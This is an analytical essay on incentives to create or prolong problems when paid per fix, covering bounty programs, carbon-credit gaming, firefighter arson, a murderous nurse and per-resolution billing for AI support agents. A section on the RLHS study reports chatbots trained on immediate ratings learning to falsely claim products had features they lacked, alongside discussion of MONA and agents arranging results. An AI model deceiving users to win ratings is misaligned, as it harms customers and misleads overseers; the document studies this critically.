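The owner of the machine could do something similar by occasionally fitting a worn belt and paying the mechanic for finding it before it snaps. The mechanic would then have a reason to inspect the belts even in a year when none would otherwise have failed. He would have less reason to check the bearings, unless the owner planted bad ones of those too.

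## How long to wait before calling a problem solved

The owner learns within hours whether the mechanic has found a planted belt. A repair takes longer to judge, because a glued part runs as well as a new one for the first seven days. Waiting longer before paying helps, but a mechanic who knows the inspection date can choose a repair that lasts just past it, and waiting has its own drawbacks.

### Paid again at every relapse

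Suppose the owner pays R for every repair that passes inspection. A temporary repair passes, then fails after D days, and the same mechanic comes back to do it again. Over a period of H days he collects about

R × H/D

while a lasting cure brings in R once. A smaller D means more money, so the most profitable temporary repair is one that fails right after the inspection.

In the running example, R is 4, the glue costs 0.5 and a new part costs 1. The table covers a period of 360 days and ignores all other faults, along with the earlier limit of one breakdown a month. It assumes that the mechanic can buy glue of any strength for 0.5 and picks one that fails the day after the inspection.

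| Day of inspection | Paid repairs in 360 days | Mechanic's gain from gluing | Owner's lost output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45 | 157.5 | 450 |
| 29 | 12 | 42 | 120 |
| 89 | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| 359 | 1 | 3.5 | 10 |

A new part earns the mechanic 3 and costs the owner 10 in lost output, whatever the inspection date. Moving the inspection from day 7 to day 89 cuts the owner's losses from gluing by more than nine-tenths, but gluing still earns the mechanic almost five times as much as curing the fault. Curing earns nearly as much as gluing only when the window is about as long as the mechanic expects to keep the work. Real glue isn't available in every strength at the same price, and an inspection on day 30 rules out any glue that can't hold for thirty days. But windows can also be much shorter than a week. Some sellers of AI support agents count a case as solved after 24 hours of silence from the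 customer.

With the inspection on day 7, gluing earns the mechanic 154.5 more than fitting a new part. He saves 0.5 of that on the first job and earns the other 154 from 44 relapses. A relapse is a manufactured problem if he allows it so that he can charge for it. If the owner called one of a hundred mechanics at random each time, the one who used the glue would rarely get the call for the relapse. He would still glue to save the 0.5, which is the timing effect on its own. When the same mechanic gets every call, he may prefer the patch even if it costs him more than a new part. With the inspection on day 89, four patches that cost him 3 each would earn him 4 in total, while a new part that costs him 1 would earn him 3. Saving on materials can't explain that choice, because the patch is a worse repair and costs three times as much.

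For a mechanic who wants to cause breakdowns, glue is also better than loosening a bolt. Loosening the bolt costs him 0.5, while glue saves him 0.5, and a failed patch looks like ordinary wear. But the same part keeps failing, and an owner who notices this can demand a one-year warranty, under which the mechanic repairs that part again for free. He would then lose 18.5 by gluing all year. Even if he glued once and fitted a new part when the glue first failed, he would make only 2.5, so his best choice is to fit the new part at the start. The warranty works like a longer evaluation window, but the owner can still pay on day 7. It requires the owner to know that the second breakdown came from the first repair, which is hard to establish if the failing part has damaged the bearing next to it.

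### What a longer wait costs

Without such a warranty, the owner might withhold the fee of 4 until the machine has run for a set time without stopping. An unserviced machine breaks down in a quarter of months for unrelated reasons. After a perfect repair, it has a 75 percent chance of running for a month without a stop, 42 percent for three months and about 3 percent for a year. With a one-year wait, the mechanic could expect to earn about 0.13 for a perfect repair, less than the part costs, so he would turn the job down. The owner would have to offer 126 to restore the expected fee of 4, and the mechanic's income would then depend mostly on luck.

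A long window also makes it harder to tell which job to credit or blame. An unserviced machine needs about three repairs a year, so a breakdown in December could come from the repair in March, July or October. If the owner withholds all three fees, the mechanic loses the fees for two good jobs, but if the owner pays all three, the mechanic earns as much for the bad job as for the others.

A longer wait also slows learning. An owner who checks after a week can test and revise a method about fifty times a year, while one who waits a year can do so only once. Adding machines would produce more results in each round, but not more rounds. A learning agent has the same difficulty, and by the time results arrive, its developers may have already replaced the version that produced them.

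Each further delay adds less information, at least on one common assumption. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, a paper on training AI advisers, compare two policies by their results over the first N steps and ask how far this comparison can be from the true one. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and a reward shrinks by the discount factor γ for each step of delay, the error is at most

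γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N is 0, about 3.1 after ten steps and about 0.4 after thirty, so most of the benefit of waiting comes early. But the result concerns expected rewards, so it leaves out the bad luck that would ruin the mechanic in the previous example. It also assumes that later harm matters less. At γ = 0.9, a factory fire a hundred steps from now counts less than 1/30,000 as much as one today.

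### Trainees and students

An agent can sometimes move the inspection date instead of adapting the repair to it. Agencies that ran job training under the US Job Training Partnership Act could do this because they had some freedom to decide when a trainee officially left the program, which was when the government measured their results. Suppose an agency needed 60 percent of the trainees who left to have jobs, and 50 of its 100 trainees had found one. It could meet the target without finding anyone else a job by discharging those 50 and 33 of the others, for an employment rate of just over 60 percent, and carrying the remaining 17 over to the next year. An agency that was certain to miss the target could discharge all its jobless trainees at once, so that they wouldn't be on its list the next year.

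Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, tested whether strategic reporting of this kind only changed the figures or also took resources, such as staff time, away from useful work. They found that it harmed the program's true goal.

Such behavior is hard to observe directly, so Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, look for it indirectly by comparing how closely a performance measure correlates with the true goal before and after rewards depend on it. If the correlation falls, people have probably started to improve the measure without improving what it was supposed to represent. Their data from a public organization fit this pattern. The machine's owner could run the same test. If passing the seven-day inspection used to predict a year of trouble-free running and no longer does once fees depend on it,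 the mechanics have probably started making repairs, such as gluing parts, that last only long enough to pass.

Employment services offer a closer parallel to the glue. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied providers whose contracts moved in stages from partly to fully results-based pay, which let them compare changes over time between contracts. Full results-based pay appeared to increase job placements among the more employable workers, but not how long the jobs lasted. The providers also selected easier clients, though this had little effect on the program's results. The study shows that paying for a result people could observe early improved that result without improving the later one. It doesn't show that anyone deliberately arranged jobs that would end, and a short job is still worth something to the person who gets it.

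In teaching, early and late results can even conflict. The US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take a fixed sequence of courses, so the best students can't all choose the same professor and those who learned little can't avoid the next course. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used this system to measure each professor's effect on the same students' results both in the professor's own course and in later ones.

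When a professor's class did well in the initial mathematics course, its students did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of mathematics and science professors with higher academic rank, more experience and more advanced degrees tended to do worse at first and better later. Student evaluations predicted results in the current course but predicted later results poorly. According to the blog post *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, the data covered over 10,000 students, and the correlation between a professor's early and later effects was negative but small.

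An academy that promoted professors on this term's results would therefore slightly favor those whose students later struggled. A plausible explanation is that these professors taught closely to the exam, though they may have believed they were teaching well. None of them earned a fee for helping students who were weak in calculus the following year, so the timing effect occurred here without any incentive to create problems.

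### Deaths around day thirty

When regulators and insurers judge hospitals by the share of patients who die within 30 days of an operation, the fixed cutoff might lead staff to keep a dying patient on life support until day 30 has passed and only then discuss stopping. The National Quality Forum (2015), which endorses measures of health care in the United States, reported in a memo that the developers of one surgical measure knew of anecdotes like this. The developers left it to local hospital ethics committees to identify and limit the practice.

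If this happened often, some deaths would move from just before day 30 to just after it. Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Changes in Survival after Cardiac Surgery Are Associated with the Thirty-Day Mortality Benchmark*, looked for such a shift in 595,089 US hospital admissions for major heart surgery from 2005 to 2009. They used a statistical method that detects changes in the trend of the daily risk of death without specifying the days in advance, and found changes at day 6 and day 30. The change at day 6 plausibly separates routine recoveries from complicated ones, but they saw no clear medical reason for an abrupt increase at day 30. They suggested that the 30-day measure might have influenced doctors, but stressed that their study could not establish the cause. The timing of the later change is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from day 20 to day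 35.

In a larger study, *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day*, Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019) examined 1,725,291 surgical admissions at 158 US hospitals in 2010 and 2011. They compared each hospital's daily death rates on days 26 to 30 with those on days 31 to 35 and found no statistically significant increase at any hospital. They also cite a study by Hua and others of coronary-bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, which likewise found no increase in deaths right after day 30.

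The hospital-by-hospital result is much weaker than the number of admissions suggests. Because they ran so many tests, Qiu and colleagues required a p-value of 0.00029 or less, which means chance alone would produce so large a difference in fewer than three of 10,000 comparisons. Their test uses only the order of the values, and there are 252 ways to divide ten daily death rates into two groups of five. Even if all five later days were deadlier than all five earlier ones, the p-value could not fall below 1 in 252, or about 0.004. If they ran the test on the ten daily rates, as their description suggests, no hospital could have shown a significant difference. The remaining evidence is the survival curve for all hospitals combined. They saw no sharp change in it around day 30, but a modest change could be missed by eye.

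There is some evidence of a change near day 30 in heart surgery, but no proof of why it occurred, and there is no good evidence that hospitals in general delay deaths. Both studies counted only deaths in hospital, so neither shows what happened to patients who had gone home or to a nursing home.

Thirty days can be too short even when nobody delays anything. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* examined seven kinds of cancer surgery in a nationwide Japanese database. The 30-day rate captured only 38.7 percent of surgery-related deaths after removal of the esophagus and 53.3 percent after removal of the right side of the colon, with the other operations in between. It took 120 to 150 days to capture 90 percent. But a measure that misses many deaths can still compare hospitals fairly if it misses a similar share at each one. For coronary bypass surgery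 in New York State, Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality*, found that extending the window from 30 to 90 days made no difference to how hospitals fared.

The window can also end with an event, such as discharge, instead of a date. The Forum's memo quotes an argument for counting every death before discharge, however late, because the hospital then gains nothing by keeping a patient alive until day 30. But the hospital might still gain by transferring the patient, unless the measure also counts deaths after the transfer.

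### Ratings before and after the consequences

Users often rate a chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, before they have acted on its advice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such ratings or comparisons to train a language model to give the answers people prefer. Liang and colleagues tested whether this training rewards advice that only sounds good, and whether showing the rater what happened next would help.

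Their main setting was a simulated shop with ten product categories. In each conversation, a customer chose among three products, each with a price and eight features such as screen resolution. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer's utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that failed a stated requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1.

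Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the training feedback in place of a human judge and simulated the consequences of a purchase. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation, and 1,200 other examples for testing. In one version of the training, the judge compared conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, it first received the simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required resolution.

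When customers gave feedback immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while utility fell, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. For Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, average utility ended at −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71 percent of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their needs. Their average rating was still 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. When feedback came after the simulated consequences instead, utility rose to 0.18 and the rating fell to 0.41. The pattern was the same for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

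Liang and colleagues then tested versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person talked to one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which measured their regret.

| Result with human participants | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after simulated consequences |
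|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart at the time, and the worse one scored slightly higher. This also partly addresses the concern about using a model as the judge, because a chatbot that had learned to mislead a model misled people too. It doesn't show that training on human ratings would have produced this behavior to the same degree.

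Simulated consequences can help even when the simulation is inaccurate. Suppose a suitable product is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and the product on offer is unsuitable. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If the chatbot lies and the customer is 90 percent sure of the claim, the customer expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rates the lie above the truth. Now suppose the customer sees a simulated outcome before giving the rating, and the simulator is wrong a fifth of the time. The lie's average rating is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than the rating for honesty. The chatbot has no incentive to exaggerate because its claims don't affect what the simulator shows. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small chatbot's own underlying model, utility still reached 0.12.

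This method is easy to apply to a shop because the important consequence can be looked up in a table. Judging a glued part would be harder, because the simulator would have to predict when the glue will fail. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over several stages.

### Whether to judge before or after the results

Their advice seems to contradict MONA, in which an overseer approves or rejects an action without seeing its results, but the two methods address different kinds of manipulation. Liang and colleagues want the judge to see consequences because a chatbot can talk the judge into a false prediction. MONA keeps actual results out of the judgment because an agent can arrange those results in its earlier steps.

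If the mechanic praises his glue, the owner may approve of it that day, but a simulation of the following month would correct the mistake. If he loosens a bolt and then repairs the damage, a simulation that starts with the repair shows a machine running well and a satisfied owner. The owner learns of the sabotage only by judging the loosening as a separate step, or by counting the breakdown against the mechanic when judging the simulated result.

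The methods can work together if an overseer judges each action by its simulated consequences and training doesn't credit the action with the reward that later steps actually earn. The agent must also be unable to influence the simulator except through the action under review. Liang and colleagues ensure this by keeping the chatbot's sales talk out of the simulator's input. In the variant of the MONA team's loan experiment that used a frozen copy of the model, the agent's summaries could sway the copy, which broke this condition.

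Even with a perfect simulation, judging a decision by its simulated result can conflict with judging it when it is made if the result is a poor measure. A perfect simulation of the first thirty days after an operation would count a patient who died on day 31 as a success. An overseer who relied on it would reward the hospital for prolonging life support until day 31, but one who judged that decision at the bedside might object.

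## Whether people and firms paid for fixes create problems

People are sometimes accused of causing harm in order to earn money or praise for dealing with it. This is more serious than a hospital keeping a dying patient on life support until day 31, which changes when the death is counted but doesn't make anyone ill. The evidence that people cause harm for this reason ranges from a nineteenth-century rumor about snakes to a murder conviction. The most useful evidence comes from chemical plants, because their operators had to report how much waste gas they made and destroyed.

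### Cobras

Historic UK's *The Cobra Effect* retells the familiar version of the cobra story, set in Delhi, and calls it anecdotal but plausible. The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue organization, searched colonial newspapers and government files for the breeders and found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Its report, *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, traces the rumor to Madras, in southern India.

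In 1872 the Madras government began to pay two annas for each venomous snake. People handed in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 the next March. The rewards cost £15,728 for the year, and in May 1873 the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper report on the cut mentioned an allegation that some people bred cobras for the money, but cast doubt on it because the supply of wild snakes in the countryside seemed unlimited.

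By 1877 the government of Bombay was refusing to raise its own rewards for killing venomous snakes, saying that this would encourage people to breed them. It cited no cases. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about breeding, and the society's secretary, H. M. Phipson, thought it highly improbable. As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. He suspected that the rumor came from people who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, so that they could claim a reward if the snakes were venomous. These people let a problem grow until they could claim a reward for it, but the eggs would have hatched anyway, and the young snakes ended up dead instead of loose.

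Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser on India, argued in 1891 that breeding venomous snakes for rewards could never be profitable because they take so long to grow. The Friends of Snakes Society considers him a good witness because he supported rewards, but that support also gave him a strong reason to dismiss the main objection to them. Phipson's account also weakens his argument, because it implies that people could claim the money for hatchlings.

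The Society cites no records from Delhi, so it hasn't disproved the Delhi version. But nobody seems to have produced contemporary evidence for that version either. The story illustrates the incentive well, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

### Rats in Hanoi

The Hanoi rat bounty of 1902 has better support, mainly because the historian Michael Vann researched it in colonial archives. The French authorities wanted to kill the city's rats because they feared plague. The campaign killed 20,112 rats on 21 June alone, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*. Officials also offered one cent for each rat's tail, which spared them disposing of the bodies.

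Hunters turned in huge numbers of tails, but the rats did not seem to become scarcer. Then people noticed live rats without tails. According to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, which draws on Vann's research, hunters had realized that it paid to cut off the tail and let the rat go on breeding. Farmers on the edge of the city began to raise rats for the bounty.

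The hunters who released their rats partly faked the result, because a tail was supposed to mean a dead rat. The farmers created the problem outright. Both strategies easily meet the payoff condition from the skeptic's argument, because rats breed fast and eat scraps, and an official who sees only a tail can't tell where it came from. A cobra breeder would have had to keep a dangerous animal that might not breed, when he could have caught wild ones instead.

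The surviving records are incomplete, and the published figures don't show how many tails came from farms, so the breeding could have been a large business or the work of a few households. Hanoi is decent evidence that people have bred pests for a bounty, but it can't show how many of the people who had the chance did so.

### Pigs at Fort Benning

Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, sometimes appears in lists of cobra effects because its pig population grew while it was paying people to kill pigs. The base began paying a bounty of $25 per tail in June 2007 and later raised it to $40. Hunters killed 1,138 pigs, and the total cost, including traps and bait, was $57,296.

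Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017), in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, used automatic cameras to estimate pig numbers in two parts of the base from July 2007 to February 2008. Density rose from 1.52 to 3.52 pigs per square kilometer in the southern area and from 1.58 to 1.95 in the northern area, though the northern increase could have been due to chance.

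They report no cases of people breeding pigs for the bounty. They attribute the growth in pig numbers partly to food. The program spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of kitchen waste as bait, though not in the northern area, where the base banned baiting. A drought was also easing, and the oaks produced an unusually large crop of acorns. Hunters may have contributed to the growth by preferring trophy animals. Adult males made up 45 percent of the pigs they killed in the southern area, and killing males does little to slow population growth because one male can mate with many females.

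The bounty may also have led to very little extra hunting. Before it existed, hunters on the base already killed an average of 939 pigs a year. The study had no similar area outside the program for comparison, so it can't show that the bounty caused the increase. Some of the growth in the southern area may have been a recovery, since the density there had been 2.74 in 2006.

This fix failed, perhaps because the bait fed the pigs it was meant to kill, and it shouldn't count as a manufactured problem. But Ditchkoff and colleagues mention earlier bounty programs that led people to commit fraud or farm animals, which they say happened when the reward seemed large enough to offset the risk of punishment.

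### Waste gas worth more than the product

HCFC-22 is a gas used in air conditioners and refrigerators. Making it also produces a little HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that most factories in developing countries used to release into the air. From 2006, factories could earn money for burning the HFC-23 through the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that let polluters in rich countries buy credits for emissions cut in poorer ones. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide. Destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned about 11,700 credits (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*).

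Destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016). The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued more than 540 million credits to 19 HFC-23 projects, about a third of all the credits it had issued.

Suppose a factory makes one tonne of the coolant HCFC-22 and 30 kilograms of HFC-23 as waste, a waste ratio of 3 percent. Burning the waste earns 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits, worth $3,510 at $10 each. In 2008 a tonne of HCFC-22 sold in China for as little as 8,000 yuan, about $1,150. China's government took 65 percent of the credit revenue in tax, but the remaining $1,230 still exceeded that price.

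In a 2007 commentary in *Nature*, Michael Wara, a researcher at Stanford, estimated that buyers would spend about €4.7 billion on credits for destroying HFC-23, when the equipment to do it would cost less than €100 million. In an interview for Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), he complained that one industry was absorbing the money rich countries were spending on emission cuts in poorer ones. A Macmillan science textbook quotes him as saying that the companies were no longer in the coolant business, and cites his calculation that in some years they earned more than twice as much from credits as from coolant.

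Overpaying for a cheap fix is wasteful, but it doesn't mean that the factories made extra waste. The scheme's designers had foreseen that they might, and they limited the credits each factory could earn in a year. In the versions of the rules that covered most projects, the limit was

11,700 × highest past yearly output of HCFC-22 × lowest past waste ratio (at most 3 percent)

Here, "the past" means a few years up to 2004. Factories that started later couldn't join, so the scheme didn't pay companies to build new ones, despite the popular claim that it did.

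The limit stopped factories from earning more credits by raising their ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 above the cut-off, but they still lost credits if they lowered it below the cut-off. For example, a factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and has a cut-off of 3 percent can earn credits for 300 tonnes of HFC-23. It earns nothing more if the ratio rises to 4 percent. But if its engineers improve the process and get the ratio down to 2 percent, it loses credits for 100 tonnes, worth $11.7 million before tax. A manager who cares only about money will therefore keep the ratio at the cut-off or just above it.

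In 2010 the campaign group Carbon Market Watch posted *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, a request to the UN to change the rules. It is based on the factories' own reports and covers 17 projects that had received credits.

| How the waste ratio behaved | Projects |
|---|---|
| Stayed at or just above the cut-off | 11 |
| Started below the cut-off, then stayed above it | 1 |
| Above the cut-off when credits were available, well below it when they were not | 2 |
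| Moved above and below the cut-off | 3 |

The eleven factories in the first row were clearly responding to the rules. Before the scheme, their ratios had mostly varied much more from year to year, so it is very unlikely that so many settled just above the cut-off by chance. But this doesn't prove that they were making more waste than before. A factory that had run at 4 percent would have had a reason to come down to 3 percent, because waste above the limit used up raw materials without earning credits.

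The two factories in the third row provide stronger evidence. Each had reached its yearly production limit early, so it could earn no credits for one reporting period. Both factories' waste ratios then dropped well below the cut-off, one of them to 1.1 percent. The equipment and managers hadn't changed, and the managers evidently knew how to make less waste. Two periods are a small sample, but the comparison doesn't require guessing what a factory would have done without the payments.

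In a 2011 journal article, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, the carbon-market researcher Lambert Schneider also reports that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could claim no credits for it. He too used the registered projects' data, so his article isn't an independent confirmation.

The production limit also changed behavior. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its limit, then slowed or stopped production until the first day of the next crediting year. It may have made some of its HCFC-22 mainly for the waste. But two factories produced less than their limit for several years, although they could have earned more by reaching it.

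Factories may also have raised their limits. The UN announced the program in 2003 but calculated the limits from output through 2004, which gave managers time to increase the output figures that would determine their future credits. Munnings and colleagues cite later work by Wara as evidence that some managers did increase them.

Producing extra HFC-23 easily met the payoff condition for a profit-seeking manager. At $10 a credit, each extra tonne brought in about $41,000 after the Chinese tax. Burning it cost less than $1,000 once the equipment was in place. The factory also lost a little over a tonne of its coolant, HCFC-22, worth less than $3,000, because HFC-23 forms when the process reacts HCFC-22 too far. The expected penalty was close to zero because the rules allowed the extra production.

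### Did the extra waste harm the climate?

When a factory makes an extra tonne of HFC-23 and burns it, almost none of the gas reaches the air. As with worthless forest credits, the harm comes from the buyer, who can use the credits to emit another 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Munnings and colleagues accept that this happened but argue that factories roughly canceled it out by also burning a lot of HFC-23 that earned no credits, because the credit limits stayed fixed while demand for coolant grew.

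One study compared the credits that 12 projects in China and Mexico received with estimates of what the factories would have emitted without the crediting scheme. In its middle estimate, the projects received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that would never have reached the air, and destroyed 5,941 tonnes without credit. Under other assumptions about growth and incentives, the result ranges from an increase in emissions of 147 million tonnes to a reduction of about 500 million tonnes, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent. The true result depends on how much HFC-23 the factories would have made without the scheme, which nobody could observe.

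If the middle estimate is right, about 14 percent of the credits were issued for no real cut in emissions, and the rules granted few enough credits elsewhere to make up for it. Factories may still have made extra waste for money. New Zealand banned the credits from its carbon market from December 2012, and the European Union did the same from April 2013. The UN later cut the permitted waste ratio to 1 percent. Munnings and colleagues suggest paying directly for the burning equipment, in which case a factory would earn nothing from an extra tonne of waste. They put the cost at about $13.6 million per factory, plus $35,000 a year to run.

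### Russian factories after the limits went

A separate UN scheme, Joint Implementation, issued credits for projects in countries that had their own emission targets. Three projects in Russia earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas. Their documents originally included safeguards against producing extra waste gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, the projects removed these safeguards in 2011 and then produced more waste gas than ever before.

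A 2015 study by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss linked a carbon-credit scheme to increased production of greenhouse gases at two factories. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* names them as KCKK Polymer, in the Kirov region, and HaloPolymer. Growing sales can't explain the rise, because Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports no matching increase in the main product.

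This is probably the best evidence of manufactured problems in any of the cases. After the payment rules changed at factories that were already operating, waste increased but ordinary production did not. Researchers could see this pattern without catching anyone in the act or finding an incriminating document. But the evidence covers only three projects, and the pattern alone doesn't show how each manager reached the decision.

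Russia's government had little reason to stop them. For every credit a country issued, it had to give up one of its own emission allowances, which should have discouraged it from issuing false credits. But Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, found that about 95 percent of the scheme's credits came from countries with a large surplus of allowances, which could give some up without cutting emissions elsewhere. The study concludes that supervision by the host country alone is not enough.

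### Firefighters who set fires

Most firefighters in the United States are volunteers, and few firefighters, paid or unpaid, earn more when there is another fire, but some still set fires. Reports by the US Fire Administration in 2003 and the National Volunteer Fire Council in 2011 describe the culprits as typically young men who joined recently and want excitement or a chance to look like heroes. An FBI study from the 1990s examined 25 cases in which 75 firefighters had set 182 fires, so evidently many of them worked in groups.

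No agency keeps a reliable national count of firefighters arrested for arson. A common estimate is about 100 arrests a year among some 1.1 million firefighters, or one in 11,000. Around 2010, police made roughly 11,000 arson arrests a year nationwide, mostly of men and boys, or about one male in 16,000. Since most firefighters are men, these figures don't show that firefighters are much more likely than other men to commit arson. Both rates are rough, and police solve only about a fifth of reported arsons.

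Firefighters may also be harder to catch than other arsonists. John Orr, a fire captain and arson investigator in Glendale, California, investigated fires that he had set. Courts convicted him of several arsons and of murdering four people who died in a 1984 hardware store fire. Orr was an experienced officer, whereas the usual profile of a firefighter arsonist is a young recruit. That profile is based on firefighters who got caught, and recruits may be worse at avoiding detection.

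In some cases the motive was ordinary pay. In 2002 Leonard Gregg, a part-time firefighter in Arizona, started a fire because he wanted the work. It merged with another and burned about 190,000 hectares. In 2017 police in Ragusa, Sicily, accused 15 volunteer firefighters of setting fires and reporting false emergencies to collect €10 an hour, paid only when they were called out. Their squad had reportedly answered about 120 calls while others answered about 40. If the accusation is true, this unusually high number of calls exposed the scheme.

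### Niels Högel

Niels Högel worked as a nurse at hospitals in Oldenburg and then Delmenhorst, in northern Germany, until 2005. He injected patients with drugs they had not been prescribed, including some that disturb heart rhythm, and then tried to resuscitate them. In 2019 a court in Oldenburg convicted him of 85 murders, in addition to earlier convictions, and acquitted him on 15 further counts for insufficient evidence. The courts found that he had wanted to impress his colleagues with his resuscitation skills. He also said that he had been bored.

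Högel got what he wanted even when patients died, because each emergency gave him another chance to perform. His reward was his colleagues' admiration, which was event-based in the terms used for the mechanic. A hospital that tracked the number of deaths on each nurse's shifts would have judged him quite differently.

He also continued for years although people around him were suspicious. The hospital in Oldenburg let him go with a good reference, and he carried on killing in Delmenhorst until a colleague caught him in the act. Investigators later exhumed more than 130 bodies but could not examine patients who had been cremated, so the true number of victims is unknown.

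The payoff condition is weak here because a life sentence should outweigh admiration for almost anyone. It can explain Högel only if he valued the attention enormously or thought he would never be caught. Nobody could have measured either in advance, so the condition is much less useful for predicting which nurse will act as he did than for predicting what a chemical plant will do.

### How common manufactured problems are

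| Case | Did causing the problem pay? | Evidence that anyone caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Cobras in India | Probably not, since wild snakes were easy to find | A rumor, with no confirmed case |
| Rats in Hanoi | Yes, with cheap breeding and weak checks | A historian's research, but no count of breeders |
| Pigs at Fort Benning | Doubtful, since wild pigs were plentiful | None, and bait and acorns offer a better explanation |
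| HFC-23 in the UN scheme | Yes, by a wide margin and within the rules | Factory records, including two periods without credits |
| Russian waste gas | Yes, once the safeguards were gone | Waste rose without matching growth in the main product |
| Firefighter arson | Only for a few, who valued excitement, praise or extra pay | Convictions, but no reliable national count |
| Niels Högel | Only by his own valuation | Court findings |

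Most of these cases are known because somebody became suspicious, so they overrepresent clumsy or extreme behavior and can't be used to estimate a rate. The factories in the first UN scheme are an exception because they all had to report their waste, whether or not anyone suspected them. The payment rules visibly shaped the waste ratio at 14 of the 17 projects, but only three of those 14 have records that directly show a factory making less waste at one time and more at another, when credits were available.

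The rate of 14 in 17 can't be applied to workplaces in general, because these factories had far more to gain than most people who are paid for fixes, and they faced no punishment. Arson by firefighters, which is a crime, seems to be very rare. Even if police caught only one culprit in 20, the usual estimate of 100 arrests would imply that about one firefighter in 550 sets a fire in a given year. The skeptic is probably right about acts like loosening a bolt, where discovery means prison or the end of a career, but it would be a mistake to be as confident where the rules permit the harmful act and the reward is large.

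None of these cases shows how often people let a problem grow, like the mechanic who ignores a failing bearing. That could be the most common kind of manufactured problem, and it would leave the fewest records.

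## How AI agents are judged on resolutions today

Some companies now charge for AI agents' work by the problem solved, and developers score other agents on whether a fault is gone. The same three questions can test each of these rules: whether preventing a problem is rewarded, when someone checks that the problem is solved, and whether anyone could profit from a problem that the agent caused or left in place.

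### Ninety-nine cents per resolution

The software company Intercom makes Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses. A business pays Intercom $0.99 per "outcome", which is usually a resolution. Intercom counts a resolution as confirmed if the customer writes something like "that helped", and as assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help, which includes not replying for 24 hours after Fin's last answer.

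A customer who gives up in frustration therefore looks the same as one whose problem is solved, and Intercom says it bills for both. It doesn't charge if Fin notices the frustration and hands over to a human, or if the customer goes silent after a question from Fin rather than an answer. It normally doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person either, but Sher gives an exception in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help article for Intercom's customers. Intercom still charges if the business has set Fin to collect information before the handover and the customer goes silent without providing it. A customer who asks for a person but gives up on a tedious form can therefore be counted as a resolution.

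Two other rules protect the business. Intercom charges at most once per conversation, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. This works like the warranty that stopped the mechanic from charging repeatedly for the same failed part. Suppose a customer can't log in, Fin suggests a workaround, and the fault returns every month for a year. The business pays at most $0.99 if the customer always writes in the same conversation, but 12 × $0.99 = $11.88 if the customer opens a new one each time.

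### A fault that keeps bringing in new customers

The refund can't help when a fault affects different people. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop each month, 300 of them because its password-reset link is broken. Fin gets those 300 into their accounts with a workaround and also resolves half of the other 700 conversations. Then somebody repairs the link.

| Each month | Link broken | Link repaired |
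|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 700 |
| Resolutions | 650 | 350 |
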